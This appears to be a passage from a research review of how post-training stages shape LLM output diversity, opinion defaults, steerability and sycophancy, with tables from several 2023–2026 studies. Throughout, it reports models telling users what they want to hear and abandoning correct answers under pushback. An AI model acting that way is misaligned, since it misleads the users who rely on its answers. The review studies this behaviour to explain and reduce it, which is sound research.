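Much of the similarity could come from human writing, since every company pretrains on large amounts of the same web text. This explains the river well but not the lighthouse, which writers seldom use. It also doesn't explain why a model gives the most common answer nearly every time instead of as often as people do.

Outputs copied from other models, through public chatbot conversations or deliberate training on their answers, better explain defaults that are rare in human writing. The names fit this account fairly well. GPT and Olmo both use Elias hundreds of times more often than novelists do, though it is neither model's favourite. Copying could have given several models the same few unusual names, and each company's later training could then have determined which one became dominant. The phrases shared by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are weaker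 evidence, because human advertising copy is formulaic too. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possible causes but did not test either.

If raters at different companies have similar tastes, they could push separate models toward the same familiar plots and metaphors. Raters are less likely to have independently chosen the same obscure name. Their influence is also hard to distinguish from that of the answers they see, since raters comparing two river metaphors can only reward a river metaphor.

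Similar reward designs could explain much of the models' agreement about which questions they prefer. Most companies train their assistants to be helpful and harmless, and the 20 models in Wang and colleagues' study preferred questions that allowed a very helpful answer and avoided obscene or risky ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear, which developers probably did not intend. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is a hidden form of the sycophancy that RLHF can produce. They describe several of the models' preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. However, they tested no base models, so they could not tell which preferences existed before post-training.

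These explanations can all be partly right, and each fits some defaults better than others. The goblin habit is unusually useful for isolating copying because it grew at one company over a known period. If other developers trained on answers from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, creature metaphors should have become more common in their later models but not in those trained on older text. Shared web data and similar raters would not produce that timing. LM Arena's plot covers only GPT models, but running the same count on other companies' models would test this directly.

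## One-sided opinions: controlled experiments on values

Comparing finished models can't show which part of training gave a model its opinions, because the models differ in their pretraining text, example answers, raters, reward models and training settings at once. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) point out in *Value Drifts* that most earlier work on models' values tested only fully trained models. They trained models on the same synthetic preference data with several algorithms and got different values from each, so a model's data alone is not enough to predict its opinions.

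*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that released instruction-tuned models struggle with steerability, which is how well a model adopts a different perspective when its prompt calls for one. In all 10 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, the instruction-tuned version's probabilities were also less accurate than the pretrained version's. These results suggest that post-training makes models worse in these ways, but the instruction-tuned models had gone through many kinds of training, any of which could be responsible. Two experiments from October 2026 avoid this problem by training copies of the same model and changing one thing at a time.

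### Varying one group's share of the answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took their training data from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They used half of the questions for training, in 25 reworded versions each, and the other half only for testing.

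Each training example used the most common answer of one of the two groups. The first group's share, p, ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. SFT trained the model to copy the chosen group's answer, and DPO used it as the preferred answer in each pair. In GRPO, a program picked one group at random for each prompt, choosing the first with probability p, and rewarded the model for giving that group's answer.

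The researchers trained each of three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. SFT always came first because the base models could not use the answer format and chose the first option on nearly every question. In the main comparison, only the last stage used a lopsided mix, and any earlier stages had equal shares.

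To score a model, the researchers took its most probable answer to each test question. If n₁ of these answers match the first group's and n₂ match the second group's, then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

The amplification score is agreement minus p when p is above 0.5, and p minus agreement when p is below 0.5. It is positive when the model is more lopsided than its data. For example, after SFT on data with 60 percent Democratic answers, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.72, so its amplification was 0.12. After SFT, DPO and then GRPO with 80 percent Democratic answers, its agreement was 0.74, so its amplification was −0.06. The model still leaned toward Democrats, but less than its data did.

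### How much each path exaggerates

The table gives amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixes from 10 to 90 percent. A model that always gave the majority opinion in its data would score 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
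| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

All five paths exaggerated the imbalance on covered questions, and the two that ended in GRPO exaggerated it least. Of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and path, only one had a negative score (Qwen on education, after SFT, GRPO and DPO). On new questions, the models still leaned toward the majority in their data, but less strongly than the data did.

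The result for SFT is surprising, because the SFT loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the shares in its data. The score may explain much of the result, because it counts only the most probable answer. If the researchers assigned Democratic answers at random to 60 percent of the examples, with 25 versions of each question, the Democratic answer would be the more common one for about 85 percent of questions. A model that matched its data perfectly would then score 0.85, so Llama's 0.72 is not evidence that SFT distorted the proportions. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification persisted but shrank on every path, most of all for SFT.

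GRPO's low scores need a different explanation. The researchers used no KL penalty in GRPO, so the best strategy was to give the majority's answer every time, but training evidently stopped well short of that. Liu and colleagues suggest that after DPO, the model puts so much probability on one answer that the eight it samples for each prompt are often the same. Their rewards then hardly differ, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Since the earlier stages used balanced data, a last stage that changed little would leave the model balanced.

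When all their data were balanced, models trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO favoured neither group overall, but they still settled on one answer to each question. Their confidence stayed above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.25 after SFT alone.

Writing out reasoning before answering also removed most of the exaggeration. For this test, GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning for each SFT and DPO answer, and in GRPO the models wrote their own. Agreement then rose at almost the same rate as the first group's share of the data. The models still leaned toward whichever group had supplied more answers.

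The exaggeration also persisted when the researchers changed the random seed, trained all the weights instead of a small added set, or added five times as many general-knowledge questions. However, when they reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers in place, the effect of the training data usually reversed too. The models seem to have learned largely which number to pick, and may not have learned opinions at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training turns a mix of answers into a default than about political or religious values.

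### Undoing a preference

Liu and colleagues next tested whether more training could remove a preference. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one further on every mix.

A second round of SFT brought each of the 11 versions to equal agreement with both parties at a mix of between 40 and 60 percent Democratic answers. DPO preserved more of the original preference. The version first trained only on Republican answers needed about 70 percent Democratic answers to become neutral. Under GRPO, the same version still sided with Republicans even when only Democratic answers earned a reward, probably because it almost never wrote a Democratic answer.

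Preferences were usually hardest to remove when DPO and GRPO were used in sequence. With DPO first, no final mix restored balance for 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo. The path that exaggerated new data least thus also retained old preferences most, which fits the idea that its last stage changes little.

Some of SFT's advantage may come from its learning rate, which was 40 times as high as that of DPO and GRPO. Each SFT step could therefore move the model much further. A comparison at matched learning rates would show how much the choice of method matters.

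Even a successful correction can be easy to undo. The researchers halved the weight changes made by the second of two training stages. Models that the second stage had moved from the Republican to the Democratic side then switched 59 percent of their Democratic answers to Republican ones, compared with 1 percent for models that had been Democratic after both stages. Two models with the same score at the end of training can therefore respond very differently to later changes, depending on what they learned first.

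### Opinions passed on through unrelated tasks

A model can also pass its opinions to another model through answers unrelated to those opinions. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings between two groups, and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They fine-tuned small student models on these answers, then measured how much more one teacher's students leaned toward the first group than the other teacher's students did.

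| Model | Gap on covered questions (points) | Gap on new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (teachers) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (student) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (student) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B (student) | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every training path, group pair and test, so the transfer is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap was small. On the 100 covered questions about party, a gap of 1.5 points amounts to one or two answers.

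Subliminal learning is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but here the largest gap on covered questions was in OLMo, which comes from a different family. A tendency to pick certain numbers could explain some of this, since the common-sense test had numbered options and paired teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they chose "1". It can't explain all of it, because the opinions also transferred through the general-knowledge test, which had lettered options, and through worked solutions to mathematics problems.

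### Training toward one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues studied a more extreme case, in which the training favours one side of a disagreement, and tested whether the model can still take the other side when told to. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's work on cultural differences between countries. One dimension runs from group loyalty to individual choice. Another runs from comfort with uncertainty to a wish for clear plans, and a typical question is whether to fix a trip's itinerary in advance.

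For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They held out every question about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing. They showed the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a habit of picking the first or second option could not produce the effect.

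The table shows average results for Llama. The default is how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt specified no perspective. A question counts as steerable only if the model followed instructions to answer from each side. For the last two rows, the model answered in its own words, and an AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
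|---|---|---|---|
| Default to the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable questions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised questions | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Lean toward the trained side in free text | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Compliance in free text when told to take the other side | 6.28 | 5.12 | 6.63 |

(The starting values of 50 percent and 4.00 follow from averaging over copies trained in opposite directions.)

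The new default extended to subjects absent from training. On questions about work and family, the model chose the trained side 99 percent of the time and could be steered on about 1 percent of them. The default also appeared in free-text answers, although the model had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

The free-text results also show that the fall in steerability from 88 to 0.9 percent overstates the loss. When given two options, the trained model almost always picked the same one, whatever the instruction. But it usually still argued for the other side when asked to do so in its own words, though less strongly than before.

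In the RLHF runs, how often Llama defaulted to the trained side depended on the KL penalty (β) and on disagreement among raters. With unanimous preference data, Llama chose that side 52 percent of the time at β = 0.2, 69 percent at β = 0.05 and 92 percent at β = 0.001. The researchers then reversed some of the preferences to imitate a divided population. At β = 0.001, Llama chose the majority side 93 percent of the time when 75 percent of the preferences favored it, about the same as with unanimous data, and 70 percent of the time when 55 percent did.

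The reward models explain most of that difference. They scored the majority's side higher on nearly every test question when the majority was 75 percent, but on only about two thirds when it was 55 percent, close to the 70 percent default. With such a weak penalty, even a tiny gap in reward makes the choice nearly certain.

Dierking and colleagues conclude that both longer training and a weaker penalty reduce steerability. The multiple-choice results support both claims, but the free-text results from RLHF support only the claim about longer training, because by the end of training, models with a weak penalty followed instructions somewhat better than those with a strong one.

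### Cannot recognise or will not comply

A model that does not follow an instruction to take the other side might be unable to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or might identify it and still not give it. To separate these cases, the researchers described one side of a dimension and asked the model which of the two answers matched it, making clear that they were not asking for its own view. A question counted as recognised if the model matched both sides to the correct answers.

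Recognition and steerability fell together during training. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. Fewer fitted the pattern of a model that recognises the right answer but does not comply.

The researchers then trained the 12 finished Llama models on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose from 0.9 to 95 percent after relatively little training, while the default mostly stayed on the trained side. There were side effects in two models: the default dropped to 35 percent in one, and the other gave valid free-text answers only 21 percent of the time.

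It is less clear that the models had lost the ability to recognise the other side. SFT had taught them to choose the same side whenever they saw two options, and the recognition test also shows two options. A model that applied this habit to every such question would fail the test even if it understood both perspectives. The free-text answers also suggest that the models kept this ability, since a model has to know what the other side thinks to argue for it. If so, recognition training might work by teaching the model to pay attention to the question again. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so training on one could directly improve performance on the other.

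A smaller experiment with Pew survey questions also weakens the case for the link. The researchers trained Llama toward the views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. On the political questions, steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66 percent, well above the original 46 percent.

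### When a narrow default is useful

Liu and colleagues think a model should ideally favour neither of two demographic groups, because its users will have many different views. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be intended and useful, as long as the user can override it. An assistant might reasonably suggest a recipe with meat or dairy to someone who has said nothing about their diet, but it should switch if the person says they are vegan. Offering a random mix of recipes would not serve either kind of user better.

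The DPO runs suggest that a model can have such a default and still be largely steerable. With the stronger penalty (β = 2), GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side nearly every time when the prompt was neutral, yet more than 80 percent of questions remained steerable. At β = 0.05, the default was about the same, but fewer than 25 percent of questions were steerable. A developer who measured only the default would miss this difference.

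An override helps only when the model knows what the user wants. In most conversations nobody states a guiding principle, so the model has to infer one from context. These experiments did not test that inference. Users can easily correct a wrong guess about a recipe, but on a political question they may not notice that the answer reflects one side's view, and so have no reason to ask for another.

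The experiments also provide little evidence of how much steerability commercial assistants have lost. Dierking and colleagues trained on one value at a time, used deliberately one-sided data, and ran each configuration only once. Both studies used multiple-choice training and mostly small models. Commercial post-training combines many aims and far more varied data, which could dilute the effect.

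### Setting a target mix of perspectives

For questions on which a narrow default is unwelcome, Dierking and colleagues propose choosing the mix of perspectives in advance. The developer specifies a target q, such as half the answers from each side, and adds a second penalty to the usual RLHF objective:

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ KL(p‖q)

Here p is the mix of perspectives in the model's answers, and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. The researchers prove that the best possible model has the mix

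p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, with α = λ/(λ + β)

where s is a perspective and p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose RLHF would give one side 98 percent of the answers and the target is an even split. With λ equal to β, the shares become 87.5 and 12.5 percent. With λ nine times as large as β, they become about 60 and 40 percent. Within each perspective, the answers keep the proportions they would have had under RLHF, so the model still favours the better-scoring arguments for each side.

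The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one AI judge to decide which prompts involve the chosen dimension and another to place each answer on a seven-point scale. In two trial runs, the researchers rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target distribution for another. The share of answers on the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 percent in one run and from 82 to 91 percent in the other. On the other dimension, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67, which still left a clear gap. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

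In theory, the method estimates the mix of answers separately for each prompt. That would take too many samples, so in practice it pools answers across all relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet an even target despite mode collapse, by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Someone who asked the same question repeatedly would still get the same view each time.

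## Which stage is responsible: measurements on open models

The opinion experiments trained new copies of a model to test each method. Researchers can also study existing models whose developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after every stage of training. They give every checkpoint the same test, and the change in results from one checkpoint to the next is the combined effect of the data, algorithm and settings used in the stage between them. In 2026, such measurements challenged the common view that RLHF is the main cause of both lost variety and sycophancy.

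### The earlier case against RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B. One pair of models summarised Reddit posts and the other followed general instructions. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in wording, meaning and logical content. Answers to the same prompt varied much less after RLHF than after SFT, although the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input. The study used SFT as the baseline, so it did not measure how much variety SFT had already removed.

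The 2024 workshop paper *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguished variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers. It found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, an early sign that the stage responsible might depend on which kind of variety is measured.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, and found that all five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions. To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH dataset for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's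 views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Optimising answers against the preference model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The researchers concluded only that human preferences were likely part of the cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the preference datasets HH and Community Alignment, along with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

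### Variety at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model, and six came from the Think and Instruct lines, each of which goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six were RL-Zero models, which Olmo's developers trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values.

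To measure variety in meaning, the researchers used a separate model to convert each answer into an embedding e of length one. Their score for K answers is

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

with the sum running over all pairs, of which there are 120 when K is 16. The score is 0 if all the answers have the same embedding, and it rises as they become less similar. On story prompts, it was 0.540 for the base model and 0.240 after SFT for Think, a loss of 56 percent. DPO brought it down to 0.205 and reinforcement learning to 0.199, which are further losses of 6 and 1 percent of the base model's score.

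The table gives the same calculation averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, preference training could hardly be the main cause, because nearly all the loss came before it. SFT also accounts for the larger average loss in the Instruct line, although Karouzos and colleagues describe that line as collapsing at DPO. DPO removed more than SFT on six of the 15 tasks, including news summaries and two sets of mathematics problems. On stories, SFT removed 49 percent and DPO 9 percent.

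Some of the lost variety was probably of little use, because a base model often strays from the request and the score doesn't separate original answers from irrelevant ones. The sampling settings matter less. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, and the base model would have averaged about 0.37 instead of 0.32 at its recommended settings.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety partly because they changed less. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for the finished Think model, and an AI judge rated their stories about as highly as the base model's. None of them was rewarded for creative writing. Reinforcement learning alone could still reduce variety. On a set of general instructions, three of the six models kept only about half of the base model's variety. These models also provide little evidence about the effects of training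 on raters' preferences.

### A second round of SFT that restored variety

The Instruct line's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so the 38 percent loss in the table is the net change over two rounds of SFT. Average variety fell to 38 percent of the base level in the first round and rose to 62 percent in the second. DPO then reduced it to 39 percent and reinforcement learning to 34 percent.

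The Instruct line is therefore useful evidence that SFT does not always narrow a model. Its examples came from more sources than Think's two teachers, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This variety could explain the recovery, but the Instruct data also left out reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions. Further training on almost any new data might also make a collapsed model's outputs more varied. Training the Instruct version directly from the base model would help separate these explanations, but nobody has done this.

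Much of what DPO removed was variety that the second round of SFT had just restored. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the variety score rose from 0.119 to 0.327 after that round, then fell to 0.158 after DPO. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.083 to 0.223, then fell to 0.075. The more varied summaries were also worse. An AI judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary 97 percent of the time after Think's SFT, 20 percent after Instruct's SFT and 95 percent after DPO. On this task at least, DPO seems to have removed many bad answers along with the variety.

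Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not restore variety on any task and conclude that the collapse lies in the weights. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the finished model's variety score on Reddit summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring 13 percent of them to the reference, down from 38 percent.

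### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model's answers can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes or because it solves problems in fewer ways. To separate these causes, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and calculated the score for all 16 answers, then again for only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, the base model scored 0.172 for all answers and 0.135 for correct ones. The finished Think model scored 0.051 and 0.050. The drop was 0.121 for all answers and 0.085 for correct ones, so about 70 percent of the drop remained after excluding wrong answers.

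The share depends heavily on the task. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 83 percent for instructions with checkable constraints, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for the MBPP programming problems and under 10 percent for the HumanEval programming problems. The scores in their appendix imply higher shares for the finished models in some cases, including nearly two thirds for MBPP, but the share still varies widely between tasks. The comparison is also imperfect because it covers only problems with at least two correct answers. The base model solved far fewer problems, so its score comes from a smaller and probably easier set.

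For programming, then, some of the apparent collapse is a gain in reliability. Stories and opinions have no correct answers to check against, so this method cannot break down their losses in the same way.

### Sycophancy in three model families

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied the checkpoint approach to sycophancy in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released checkpoints and post-training data for each stage.

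The measurements come from three tests. In SycEval, the model answers mathematical and medical questions and then receives increasingly forceful rebuttals. The test measures how often it abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. In the Perez test, the model reads a description of a user's background and beliefs, then chooses which of two positions it supports. A score of 50 percent would mean that the model agrees and disagrees with the user equally often. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating people who have behaved badly or accepting a doubtful premise.

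The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers at each checkpoint.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
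| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92 percent of what the model scored after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of those four cases were for OLMo 3, whose score rose on every test.

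The 92 percent figure means less on the Perez test, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50. Measured from 50, Tülu 3 had 83 percent of its eventual tendency to agree after SFT, and each base model already had about half the tendency of its finished version. On ELEPHANT, the base models had between 55 and 64 percent of the final scores, and nearly all the later increase came before preference training.

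On SycEval, every base model scored higher than its finished version. These scores may partly reflect instability, since a base model might change its answer simply because it answers inconsistently. Comparing only base and finished models also hides large changes between them. SmolLM3 dropped to 24.5 percent after mid-training, then rose to 53.4 percent after SFT.

The largest late increase came after preference training, when Olmo 3's final stage, reinforcement learning, raised its Perez score by 11.7 points, more than SFT and DPO combined, and its SycEval score by 4.1. Yang and colleagues call this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but if the tested version was also trained with an AI judge for general chat, as Olmo 3 Think was, the increase could have come from the judge's preferences. In Tülu 3, the last stage changed no score by more than 1.5 points.

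### Sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training examples. They gave each model pairs of answers, one agreeing with a user and one disagreeing, and averaged the difference in its internal activations to get a direction associated with agreement. They then measured how strongly examples from each dataset activated that direction.

SFT and preference examples had the same average sycophancy score in SmolLM3. SFT examples scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference examples scored higher in OLMo 3. The models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that SFT provides more total exposure to sycophancy.

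That inference is weaker than the checkpoint results. DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so the average score of its data is poor evidence of what the model learns. The preferred answers did score higher than the rejected ones in all three families, which suggests that the pairs somewhat favour agreement. The direction may also respond to a cheerful tone, since the top datasets often described invented personas and contained words such as "pleased" and "glad". Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations barely increased its sycophancy, from 27.2 to 28.0 on a 100-point scale, although it had a much larger effect in the other two models.

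### How much a model yields and on which questions

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, most of them from pretraining. Their design deals with the problem of unstable base models. In one trial, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers insert a verdict as if the assistant had already given it, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Their measure of capitulation is

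S = P(changes verdict after opposing opinion) − P(changes verdict after neutral remark)

averaged over both inserted verdicts and all 240 stories. The neutral remark is an important control. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B dropped the inserted verdict with an average probability of 0.46 even when nobody had objected.

With this correction, most lineages still yielded to pressure before post-training, but the behaviour appeared at different points in training. In OLMo 3, S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when the data began to include instructions. In Apertus 8B, S was 0.10 in the base model and 0.27 after SFT. K2-Horizon already yielded at its first available pretraining checkpoint. Post-training then raised S in some lineages and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11.

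Some of the evidence conflicts. Huang and Cai cite a study, still under review, in which base models seldom gave up their correct answers when a user simply challenged them, while post-trained models did so more often. The difference may arise because a model can treat an inserted verdict differently from an answer it would have given itself.

Huang and Cai then asked which questions a model yields on, since two models with the same average can yield on different ones. They used each earlier checkpoint's pattern of yielding to predict the finished model's pattern, after accounting for how that checkpoint behaved without pressure. Their score is the share of the remaining prediction error that the checkpoint's pattern removes, so 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no help.

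Base models had a median score of only 0.03, so post-training largely determined the pattern. In OLMo 3, the score rose during DPO by only 0.02 for Think (from 0.89 after SFT to 0.91) but by 0.39 for Instruct (from 0.53 to 0.92). These increases are more informative than the high scores after DPO, because a checkpoint near the end of training would resemble the finished model even if DPO had not created the pattern. Variety also changed little during DPO for Think and much more for Instruct.

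Models with the same base can therefore have quite different weaknesses. In the peanut story, the probability that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 when it was given an opposing opinion. For Meta's assistant, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, it rose from 0.49 to 0.60. A test of the base model would not have predicted this difference.

### Story texture and the choice of measure

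Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, examined how the stories written by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model change at each stage of training. They took published stories, mostly from *The New Yorker*, cut them off partway through, had each checkpoint write five continuations, and compared these with the original endings.

One measure was how unevenly a story changes topic. The score is the standard deviation of the distances in meaning between consecutive sentences, divided by their mean. A story that stays on one subject and then shifts abruptly has a high score. Human endings averaged 0.105, the base model's 0.096, the SFT model's 0.089 and the DPO model's 0.081. Reinforcement learning made no further difference.

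The model's endings also became emotionally flatter. Conflict was the main emotion in about 47 percent of the base model's sentences, compared with 20 percent in human endings. By the end of training, that share had fallen to 7.5 percent. Neutral sentences rose from 13 to 45 percent, compared with about 29 percent in human endings.

Which stage appears responsible for the loss of variation in writing style depends on whether the baseline is the base model or human writing. Style varied about six times as much between the base model's stories as between human ones. SFT reduced this variation to 0.84 times the human level, and DPO reduced it further to 0.49 times. SFT therefore accounts for about 94 percent of the drop from the base model, but it left variation close to the human level, and DPO then took it well below that level.

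A third comparison measured variation in style only among the five continuations of the same opening. This variation fell to 83 percent of the base level after SFT, then to about 40 percent after DPO and reinforcement learning. By this measure, SFT caused less than a third of the loss. Li and colleagues note that the base model received plain text, while the later models received a chat template and an instruction. The change at SFT, unlike the change at DPO, therefore includes the effect of a new prompt format.

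These results are compatible with the large loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found in stories after SFT. They measured diversity of meaning in stories written from short prompts, which allow almost any plot. A long opening already fixes the characters and the situation, so its continuations can vary less in meaning but can still differ in style.

### Why no single stage is to blame

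In these open models, much of the narrowing and sycophancy appears before preference training, so RLHF and DPO cannot be the general explanation for either. SFT is not the general explanation either, because mid-training sharply increased yielding in OLMo 3, DPO reduced stylistic variety within the same story opening, and reinforcement learning added most to OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions.

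The training data may explain part of the variation. Kirk and colleagues trained their summariser on summaries by Reddit users, while Olmo 3 Think learned from two teacher models. The summariser's outputs may therefore have been more varied after SFT, leaving more variety for RLHF to remove than DPO could remove from Olmo 3 Think. The models also differ in size, algorithm and much else, so this explanation remains untested.

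The order of the stages also affects which one appears responsible. Suppose SFT and preference training would each reduce variety to 40 percent on its own, and neither could reduce it further. Whichever came first would appear to cause the whole loss, and the second would appear to have no effect. This may have happened in the Think line, where SFT left DPO little variety to remove. In the opinion experiments, the effect of the last stage also depended on what came before it. A fairer test would train several copies of the same base model, leaving out a different stage in each.

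Even clear evidence that a habit appears at one stage may not identify its original source. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the SFT data was written by other models that had already gone through preference training. An open model could learn sycophancy from SFT answers that are agreeable because raters at another company rewarded agreement. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that the human-written answers in the Stanford Human Preferences data activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did. That fits the idea that the sycophancy came from the training of those earlier models, but human writers may also use fewer of the cheerful words that seem to raise activation. Training one copy of a model on human answers and another on assistants' answers to the same prompts would test the idea more directly.

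## What restores variety, and what that shows about the cause

Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if new wording brings back answers the model had stopped giving, post-training changed what the model writes by default without erasing those answers. The quick recovery of steerability after recognition training suggested something similar for opinions. Retraining is a less direct test because it might teach the answers again, but it can show which part of training narrows a model's answers if researchers change only that part.

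### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues introduced a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling in the same paper that proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The model writes a number after each joke, such as 0.18 or 0.07. A user who needs only one joke can have a program pick one at random, weighted by those numbers.

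The method assumes that a collapsed model gives its most probable response to any prompt. When asked for one joke, it therefore gives the same joke every time. When asked for five, its most probable response is a list, which normally contains five different jokes. The model also generates each joke with the earlier ones in its context, as it did with the single prompts that gave raters more varied candidates.

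The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 answers to each prompt. The table gives the average diversity of meaning across models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

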